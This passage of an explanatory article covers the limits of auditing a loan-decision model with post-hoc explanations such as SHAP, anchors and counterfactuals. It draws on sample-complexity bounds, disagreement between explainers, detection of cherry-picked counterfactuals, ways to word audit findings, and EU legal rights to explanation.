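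The auditor can check a rule only against other cases in its region. Suppose the data are uniform in 30 dimensions and a region covers half of each axis. It contains

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{30} \approx 9.3 \times 10^{-10}$$

of the population, or about one point in a billion. Even if the auditor has a million decisions, the chance that any other applicant falls in a particular region is about 0.1%. An anchor with only five conditions, each of which half the population meets independently, would cover 3% of the population.

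Pooling the results has limited value. Across a million of the 30-dimensional regions, the auditor would find about 930 cases where another applicant falls in a region, nearly all in different regions. Suppose the rule is wrong in 10% of these cases. If every rule is wrong on a tenth of its region, the explainability loss with $\gamma = 0.2$ is 0. If a tenth of the rules are wrong everywhere in their regions and the rest are perfect, the loss is 0.1. The auditor cannot distinguish these two possibilities with a single check per region.

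Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's lower bound makes this precise. It applies to any auditing method and any population with a continuous feature, such as income. For some model and some set of explanations, the auditor's estimate will be inaccurate at least a third of the time if she has no more than

$$n = \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

cases, where $\varepsilon$ is the larger of her two error tolerances and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\varepsilon$, the number of cases she needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The proof constructs models that look identical to anyone who has seen fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ points in each region.

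The upper bound comes from a method that splits the cases in two and uses one part to check the explanations in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, it needs

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerance on the threshold and $\varepsilon_2$ the tolerance on the result. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$, the second term is 80,000 for the five-condition anchor and about 2.7 trillion for the 30-dimensional region.

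Sometimes an honest provider must use tiny regions. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule that applies within a ball around that point either is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

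In real data, a region can contain more of the population than in these examples, because features are often correlated. If all 30 columns rose and fell together, a region covering half of each axis could contain half the population. But passing this check would only establish that the rules match the model, and the explanations could still be misleading in other ways.

### How much an honest explanation reveals

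Even if the auditor trusts every explanation, she may learn little about how the model treats anyone else. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model could be, given what the auditor already knows. Learning the model's output at $x_0$ narrows this set to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the functions that give the same output there. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions for which the same explanation would also be correct.

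An explanation is *informative* if the remaining set is less complex:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels on $n$ random points:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If the set can fit the labels as well after the explanation as before, the auditor is no better at predicting what the model does elsewhere.

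For a linear model, the output and gradient at one input determine the whole function, so the gradient is highly informative. For a decision tree, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it rules out only trees with a boundary at $x_0$ and leaves the complexity unchanged. The table gives the main results for other cases.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
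| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| Counterfactual | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the provider guarantees that no closer counterfactual exists |
| SHAP (interventional) | A tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
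| Anchor without exceptions | – | The anchor covers a positive share of the population |

The negative results have similar proofs. One can usually alter a function that fits the random labels so that it also matches the explanation. For gradients, changing the function in a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$ is enough. This is harder for SHAP because it uses the model's outputs across the population, but its scores at $x_0$ depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can fit the labels in leaves so small that they avoid all such inputs.

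A limit on how fast the gradient can change removes this freedom. Suppose an applicant's credit score rises by 0.1 for each extra £1,000 of income, and the slope changes by at most 0.01 per £1,000. An extra £2,000 would then raise the score by between 0.18 and 0.22. Without the limit, the slope at the applicant's current income implies nothing about the effect of £2,000. The provider could disclose such a limit for the whole model, or attest that the explanation changes slowly within a stated neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues prove that this second, local guarantee is enough for gradients if their size is bounded.

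An explanation that is uninformative in this sense can still help an auditor. A counterfactual that changes only an applicant's postcode rules out every function that ignores postcode, although the remaining functions are just as complex as before. Explanations can therefore support the weakest claim of dependence, but the theorem prevents the auditor from extending what she saw to other applicants.

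Günther and colleagues argue that more uninformative explanations would not help. They leave open how many informative ones an auditor would need to conclude that a model discriminates. They also doubt that current methods are suitable for the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* considers an auditor who sees a feature's score and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to that feature near the input. The output might rise or fall with the feature, for instance, or it might change or stay flat. Her *sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second description, that she correctly chooses it. Her *specificity* is the equivalent for the first description. The main theorem is

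$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignored the score and tossed a coin would do equally well, with 50% on both.

The theorem applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and other methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline, and linear if the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of their scores. The theorem also assumes that the features are continuous, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input, and that the model class is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not.

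A model whose only feature is income shows why the theorem holds. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.6 and the population's average is 0.4. By completeness, income must get an attribution of +0.2, whether the model's output rises, falls or stays flat near the applicant's income. The average can be 0.4 in all three cases because it depends mainly on other people's scores.

The worst case might be rare, so the paper also considers a simple family of models, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For one choice of input and baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models. The paper then tests neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. For each sampled feature, the experiments measured how the output responded to changes of up to 10% of the feature's range, and whether the attributions predicted that response. SHAP and integrated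 gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, LIME and smoothed gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

These experiments tested small changes, while SHAP compares an applicant with the whole population. This may be why SHAP did better when Chen and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features of loan applicants with their average values. For images, the researchers treated each pixel as a feature, so the results may not apply to larger regions such as a source tag.

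The paper's alternative is to query the model directly. Suppose the output changes no faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. According to the paper's formula, each random query within that range has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five queries find it 92% of the time. For ten features that may act only in combination, the chance per query falls to $0.4^{10}$, and the auditor needs roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance of finding the effect. This test never raises a false alarm, but it requires a known limit on how fast the output can change.

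Explainers that mask parts of the input also need enough queries. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats an explanation as a message that the explainer has to recover from the model's answers, each of which carries limited information. There are about 75 million ways to choose five important patches out of 100, so if each answer is a yes or no, no method can always identify the right five with fewer than 27 queries. An unstable explanation may therefore mean that the explainer made too few queries. The paper also finds that standard methods can fail even when the answers contain enough information.

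### Explanations that save queries

Some explanations let an auditor test far fewer inputs if she knows what type of model she is auditing. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who chooses her own inputs and receives a truthful output and explanation for each. She wants to know whether changing one feature alone ever changes the prediction. Without explanations, she can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of pairs give different outputs, she needs to test 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

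For a linear classifier, an auditor can learn which features the model uses from a single query for the closest counterfactual, because the shortest path to the decision boundary is parallel to the model's weights. If the weights are 3 for income, 0 for age and −4 for debt, the counterfactual changes income and debt in the ratio 3 to −4 and leaves age alone. The auditor can therefore conclude that the model never uses age, but only if she knows that the model is linear.

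Anchors are less reliable. In the worst case, they add no information beyond the model's outputs, because an anchor can be accurate even if it extends only away from the decision boundary. But in an experiment with census data, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to estimate a linear model's weights to a given accuracy.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path that the input took through the tree. Yadav and colleagues' method keeps choosing inputs that lead down new branches until the feature appears on a path. At worst, it visits every node. For a tree with 188 nodes trained on census data, the method needed an average of 11 queries to find that the tree used gender, compared with 248 for random testing. For a tree with 1,030 nodes trained on credit data, the figures were 54 and 905. Part of this difference may come from the stopping rules. Random testing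 continues until an output changes, while the path method stops as soon as the feature appears, even if all the branches of that split lead to the same prediction.

All these savings depend on the provider's honesty. If the bank answered every query using a different model, the auditor could not tell from the answers. If the outputs were genuine but the explanations might be false, she could check an anchor by sampling inputs that meet its conditions. Under the bound that Yadav and colleagues use, she would need about 18,400 samples to be 95% sure that her estimate of the anchor's accuracy is within one percentage point. They therefore recommend testing random pairs without explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

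### Why a global explanation can be easier to compute

One might expect a global explanation to be harder to compute than a local one, because it covers more inputs. For explanations that consist of a set of features, two papers from 2026 prove the opposite. They measure a set $K$ by how often two inputs that agree on those features get the same output:

$$v(K) = E_x\Big[P_z\big(f(z) = f(x) \,\big|\, z_K = x_K\big)\Big].$$

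The inner probability is the local version, for one input $x$. The global version averages it over the population.

Suppose that, in the invented loan model, half of applicants earn £45,000 or more, a quarter earn less than £30,000, and a fifth of applicants at every income level live in flagged postcodes. The table shows how often another applicant with the same known features gets the same decision. The middle column is for an applicant in the middle income band whom the bank refused because of her postcode.

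| Features known | Same decision as the refused applicant | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 58% |
| Income band | 20% | 92% |
| Postcode | 50% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Adding income lowers the refused applicant's figure from 30% to 20%, because most people in her income band get a loan. The average, however, can never fall when a feature is added. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves this for any model and uses it to justify a simple algorithm, which starts with all the features and removes them one at a time as long as the average stays above a target. When it can't remove any single feature, removing several wouldn't work either, so the remaining set is minimal. This reasoning fails for a single applicant, because removing another feature can raise the figure again.

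If the population is a fixed dataset, the algorithm runs in a reasonable time for any model that runs quickly. The local problem is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Finding the smallest set is harder still. If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm can find a global set whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest, but no such guarantee is possible for local explanations.

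But the global explanation that is easy to compute can omit the feature the auditor is looking for. With a target of 90%, the algorithm would return income alone, even though postcode decides the outcome for a quarter of applicants. Only a target of 100% would show that the omitted features never matter in that population.

Greedy algorithms that add features one at a time can also miss interactions. If an output depends only on whether an even number of three yes-or-no features are "yes", no single feature or pair of features helps predict it. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* avoids this by splitting the model into components that each involve a particular combination of features. It estimates the large components from queries and chooses the set of at most $k$ features that captures the most. With high probability, the result is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible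 set.

In tests on neural networks trained on nine real datasets, this method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a greedy method. The greedy method always came within 1.8 percentage points of the best score and finished in a fraction of a second. The new method took between 4 and 41 minutes to choose five features on the datasets reported in detail. With about 60 features, it took several hours and its guarantee was no longer meaningful.

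The method draws each feature separately, so its simulated population can include impossible people. For a network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, the best three features were whether a person was over 31, whether they had more than two prior offences, and whether they were under 25. Some of the simulated people were both over 31 and under 25.

### Trained models and auditors with full access

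The negative theorems require only that some troublesome model exists, and a model trained on real data may not have the same problem. Gradients and LIME beat guessing on some tabular datasets, and typical anchors were more useful than the worst case suggested. Günther and colleagues also cite accurate image classifiers whose gradients change slowly. Nobody knows how often trained models resemble the constructions in the proofs, and the same is true of the ring-shaped dataset on which SHAP misses a dependence. But an auditor can't infer from a model's accuracy that it is smooth. Someone has to establish a limit on how quickly that model's gradients change, and a provider with something to hide has an incentive to choose a model that is hard to audit.

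Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who can run it on inputs of her choice can generate inputs in a tiny region instead of waiting for applicants to fall there. About 740 are enough to estimate a rule's accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Generating realistic inputs is still difficult, because she has to know how the features are related.

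With that access, she may not need the explanations as evidence. She can switch postcodes on a random sample of applications and compute a confidence interval, which is valid however complex the model is because it depends only on random sampling. Explanations can still suggest which features to switch.

To prove that a feature never matters, an auditor needs to know something about the model's structure. She can read the feature's weight in a linear model or follow every path in a decision tree. For a large neural network with no known limit on how fast its output changes, no finite number of queries can prove this, and she can give only an upper bound on how often the feature matters in the population she sampled.

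## Selective reporting and how to write up the finding

The bank's auditor can run a sound test and still mislead her readers if the report includes only selected results. Suppose the model uses a postcode strategy on 5% of applications. A random sample of fifty applications has an 8% chance of including none of them. If the bank draws ten such samples and reports only the one with the fewest postcode cases, there is a 55% chance that the reported sample has none. Every explanation in it would be accurate, and the bank could truthfully say that it had drawn the cases at random.

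A reporter can also choose which explainer to use, which settings to run it with, and which of several valid explanations of the same decision to present. An auditor who draws the sample herself stops the bank from choosing the examples, but the bank may still choose how to explain each one.

Changing the settings can even reverse a result. Suppose a model's credit score rises by 0.01 for each £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £30,000. If the reference value is the average income of £40,000, her income gets an attribution of −0.1. If the reference value is zero, it gets +0.3. With the same model and explainer, the bank could report that her income hurt her application or that it helped. Sarpong and Commey count the reference value as one of five choices that define an attribution method. The others are how it treats absent features, what path it follows from the reference to the input,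 which altered inputs it tries, and what quantity it divides among the features. They argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

Providers can also manipulate explainers, or build models whose explanations look harmless when their decisions are not.

### When explainers disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one explainer to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against the refusal in another. Twenty-four said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order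 and their signs.

Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both.

The researchers then compared six explainers: LIME, a SHAP approximation called KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), gradient × input (which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value) and integrated gradients. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. Agreement on the top five features looked better, but this is a weak test when the data have only seven features.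 Any two sets of five must share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and random sets would average 0.71.

Disagreement was worse for text. When the explainers scored the words of news sentences, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the regions being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP scored large patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had one of 0.001.

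Two explainers can disagree without either being wrong. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is probably because gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two measure contributions. A feature with a slope of 3 and a value of 0 gets a gradient score of 3 and a gradient × input score of 0. Both scores are correct, so a researcher can easily defend reporting whichever one they prefer.

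In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient × input in 7.0%. They most often cited a method's theory or publication date (33% of answers) or said that one explanation fitted their intuition better (32%). Relying on intuition is dangerous in an audit, because someone who expects an unbiased model will tend to keep the explanation that shows no bias, even without intending to deceive anyone.

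Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's often-repeated finding that 86% of practitioners had no principled method therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree more, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement is already weak evidence that explanations are right, and such training would make it weaker. It is safer for an auditor to report the results of every explainer she ran, and to settle conflicts between them by changing the input and checking how the model's output changes.

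### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Even one explainer applied to one decision can produce several valid explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define what it means to choose among them unfairly. Their definition starts from the provider's full procedure, which consists of a set of models $\mathcal{F}$, a set of explanation methods $\mathcal{A}$ and a criterion $u$ that scores how good each explanation is. If a method involves chance, each random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) counts as a separate method. The possible explanations for an input $x$ are then

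$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}.$$

The provider ranks the explanations by $u$ and breaks ties with a fixed rule. An explanation is *cherry-picked* if it is not at the top of this ranking.

In the paper's example, a model rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary contract and earns €25,000. The procedure produces five counterfactuals, each describing an applicant the model would accept.

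| Option | Income | Gender | Contract | Age | Features changed | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the bank's criterion is to change as few features as possible, option A is the best explanation. A bank that would rather not mention gender might give the applicant option C instead, which is cherry-picking by the definition.

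But the bank could look at all five options first and then announce that its criterion is the shortest distance. To calculate the distance, it rescales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across these cases and counts a change of gender or contract as 1. For options C and A, this gives

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.025 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.044.$$

Option C now comes first. Distance is a standard criterion, so neither the explanation nor the stated rule would look suspicious. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment *omittance*, because the bank leaves out the criterion it really used.

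Option C is also true, and the applicant could act on it by finding a permanent job. But she would not learn from it that the model would accept a man of her age, on the same type of contract, with an income of €28,000. An auditor who obtained option A would still need to run another test, because option A changes income as well as gender. If the model refuses a woman who is otherwise identical to the man in option A, its decision depends on gender.

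### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested detection on the Adult dataset, US census records used to predict income. They trained a random forest and generated counterfactuals with a program called DiCE. The version they used replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from another record, then tries two features, and so on until the prediction changes. Running it with ten random seeds produced up to ten explanations per person. When it had an alternative, the simulated provider avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

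When the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the shortest distance, an auditor with the model, the code and the seeds reran the procedure for the first ten people and found that some reported explanations were not the best available. When the provider instead claimed to change as few features as possible, she found nothing wrong in the same ten cases. She had to check the first 100 people to find eight whose reported explanations were worse than an alternative. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the problem 43% of the time.

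The provider may also have avoided the sensitive features in more than those eight cases. Many explanations change the same number of features, and readers can't detect a swap between two of equal rank unless the provider has stated how it breaks ties.

An auditor who doesn't know the seeds can only check whether the explanations look worse than expected. To test this check, Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seed 50 times and DiCE's seed 50 times. They ran each version twice, once allowing changes to all features and once barring changes to the sensitive ones, and averaged the results over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average and so scored better than the unrestricted ones. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and barring some features may lead it to a simpler one. A provider that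 hides the role of sex may therefore appear to give unusually good explanations.

The table shows what each level of access allows.

| What the auditor has | What she can check | What could still escape her |
|---|---|---|
| The model, code, seeds and stated criterion | Whether each explanation follows from the stated procedure and ranks first | Unreported runs, or a criterion the provider chose after seeing the results |
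| Only part of this, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the explanations fall within the range that plausible seeds or models would give | Deliberate selection within that range as well |
| The explanations alone | Very little, unless she knows what type of model it is | Almost any selection |

Knowing the type of model helps because some sets of explanations are impossible for simple models. In a linear model with income and gender as inputs, a higher income either helps everyone or harms everyone. Suppose a bank tells a woman that she needs to earn more than €50,000 to succeed, and tells a man that he would have succeeded if he had earned less. If the bank says both explanations come from the same linear model, it must be wrong about the model or the explanations.

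Cherry-picking is much easier to prove than to rule out. An auditor can prove it by finding one better explanation that the stated procedure could have produced. To rule it out, she would have to compare the provider's reported explanation with every alternative, and even then she would know only that the explanation follows the stated procedure.

### Safeguards and their limits

The auditor should draw the sample herself, at random, from a complete list of decisions, so that the provider can't pick flattering cases. If the bank has left out the applications that its staff withdrew or reclassified, even a random draw will miss them. To check for missing applications, she can compare the length of the list with a figure from another source, such as the number of applications in the bank's annual accounts.

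Before anyone sees a result, she should also write down the population, the sample size, the explainers and their settings, the criterion and tie-breaking rule, and how large a change in the output counts as an effect. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the seeds by policy, or averaging over a set announced in advance, so that the provider can't choose among them. They also recommend limiting a search by the number of steps instead of time, since a faster computer would get further in a minute and might find a different explanation.

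A bank could try a thousand seeds in private and then "announce" the most flattering one in advance of the audit. To prevent this, the auditor can choose the seeds after the bank has handed over a fixed copy of the model. Even a procedure that is fixed in advance can hide what the model depends on. If the bank openly adopted a rule that explanations must never change gender, every explanation could rank first under that rule and none would reveal that gender matters. Hinns and colleagues assume in their definition that the procedure is sound, so someone has to judge that separately.

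Unwelcome results are harder to hide when the auditor publishes every result, including failed runs, explainers that gave a different answer and features that had no effect. If the cases contain personal data, she can publish one line per case with the edit and its result, and leave out the applicant's details. She should also state how many attempts she made to get each example, as Anthropic's researchers did when they reported how often their attribution graphs had been useful. But readers cannot confirm that the published results are complete. Hinns and colleagues stress that rerunning the provider's code shows that a result is possible, not that it is typical of the provider's runs.

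Finally, someone with no stake in the claim should try to refute it. If the claim is that age has no effect, this person looks for applicants whose decisions change with age, starting with unusual cases and cases on which the explainers disagree. Cases found this way can't show how common the effect is, so the auditor has to keep them separate from the random sample. If this person finds no such applicants, the write-up should state how many inputs they tried and where they looked, since a short search in the wrong place is weak evidence for the claim.

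### Wording the finding

Only a test that changes the postcode can support the claim "The model relies on postcode." The statement "SHAP ranked postcode third" describes only the explainer's output. The table gives an example sentence for each of the four kinds of claim about the invented loan model.

| Claim | Model sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "When we switched only the postcode on application 1182, the model's decision changed from refusal to approval." | Two inputs that differ only in this feature, and a record of the model version |
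| Prevalence | "We switched the postcode on 400 applications drawn at random from those of 2026, and 100 decisions changed (25%; 95% interval 21% to 29%)." | A random sample from a named population, the same edit in every case, and an interval |
| Ranking | "On the same 400 applications, switching the postcode changed more decisions than moving income by £1,000 (25% against 3%; 95% interval for the difference 17 to 27 points)." | The same cases for both features, a stated size for each change, and an interval for the difference |
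| Absence | "Changing the applicant's age to 25, 45 or 65 altered none of 400 randomly drawn decisions, so we are 95% confident that these changes affect at most 0.75% of applications." | A random sample and a list of the changes tried |

An existence claim, meaning a claim that something happened at least once, is the only kind that selective reporting can't undermine. The decision on application 1182 changed, however many cases the auditor searched before she found it. But one case doesn't justify writing "often" or "typically", and if the model's answers vary between runs, she still needs to repeat the runs.

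It is easy to overstate a prevalence claim. If a fifth of middle-band applicants live in flagged postcodes, about 20 of the 100 changed decisions would go from refusal to approval and 80 from approval to refusal. The model refused only those 20 people, or 5% of the sample, because of where they live. The other 80 were approved but would have been refused if they had lived in a flagged postcode. A careful report states both that postcode affects a quarter of decisions and that it leads to refusal for one applicant in twenty.

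An auditor who reports a ranking should name the measure used, since another measure might reverse the order. If the interval for the difference between two features' scores includes zero, the auditor should write that the test did not establish an order, even if one feature scored higher.

Reporting only that "we found no effect" is too weak, because someone who hardly looked could truthfully say the same. An auditor can claim that "the model does not use age" only if she can prove it from the model's structure. If the bank's model has no column for age, she can write: "The model receives no information labelled as age. We did not test whether other columns reveal it."

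An auditor who has only the bank's explanations should not present any of these claims as her own findings. She could write: "Postcode was among the five highest-scoring features in 31 of the 200 explanations that the bank supplied. The bank chose the cases and the explainer, and we could not run the model." A regulator reading this can see what further access would be worth demanding.

An auditor also needs evidence from outside the model to call a dependence a shortcut. The edits show that postcode affects the model's decisions, but judging whether it is a valid reason to refuse a loan requires knowledge of lending, the law and the borrowers. The auditor should report who made that judgment and on what grounds.

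### Legal duties and outside access

European law gives individuals some rights to an explanation, mostly a local one. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article entitles a refused applicant to ask why the bank refused her, but not to know how often postcode decides other people's applications.

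The Act covers the system as a whole through separate duties. Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation on matters such as the system's general logic and testing. This documentation is for the authorities, not for applicants. Under the Act as amended in 2026, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. A global claim about discrimination is therefore more likely to come from such a body than from an individual's request.

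The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for systems like the bank's, including technical documentation, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, obligations that the amendment does not address keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed.

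The Act's rules for high-risk systems also exempt older systems. If a private bank puts its loan model into service before December 2027, the rules will apply only if the design changes significantly after that date, so the bank could keep using an unchanged model for years without these duties.

Data protection law already offers another route. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check (C-203/22). It held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but the Court suggested that telling the person how far different data about them would have changed the result could be enough.

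This comes close to asking for a counterfactual, so the company may still be able to choose which change to mention. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides what the person may see. This could reveal a withheld explanation, but only in one person's case. The right is also narrower than Article 86 in one respect. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, explains that the data protection rules on automated decisions cover only decisions made without human involvement, whereas Article 86 also applies when a person uses the system's output to make the decision.

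Hinns and colleagues want regulators to agree on a standard procedure for each field, such as banking, so that providers have fewer choices. Official standards are well behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are in development, so banks still have a good deal of freedom in how they generate and select explanations.

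None of these individual rights lets an independent auditor run the model. In late 2026, some AI companies voluntarily gave outside evaluators much deeper access. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently on work within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

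This kind of access lets evaluators choose many of their own cases and tests, so they depend less on what the company decides to show them. But the agreed scope and the redactions still give the company some control over what readers learn. So an evaluator's report should state which questions were out of scope, how much the company removed, and whether the missing material would weaken any conclusions.
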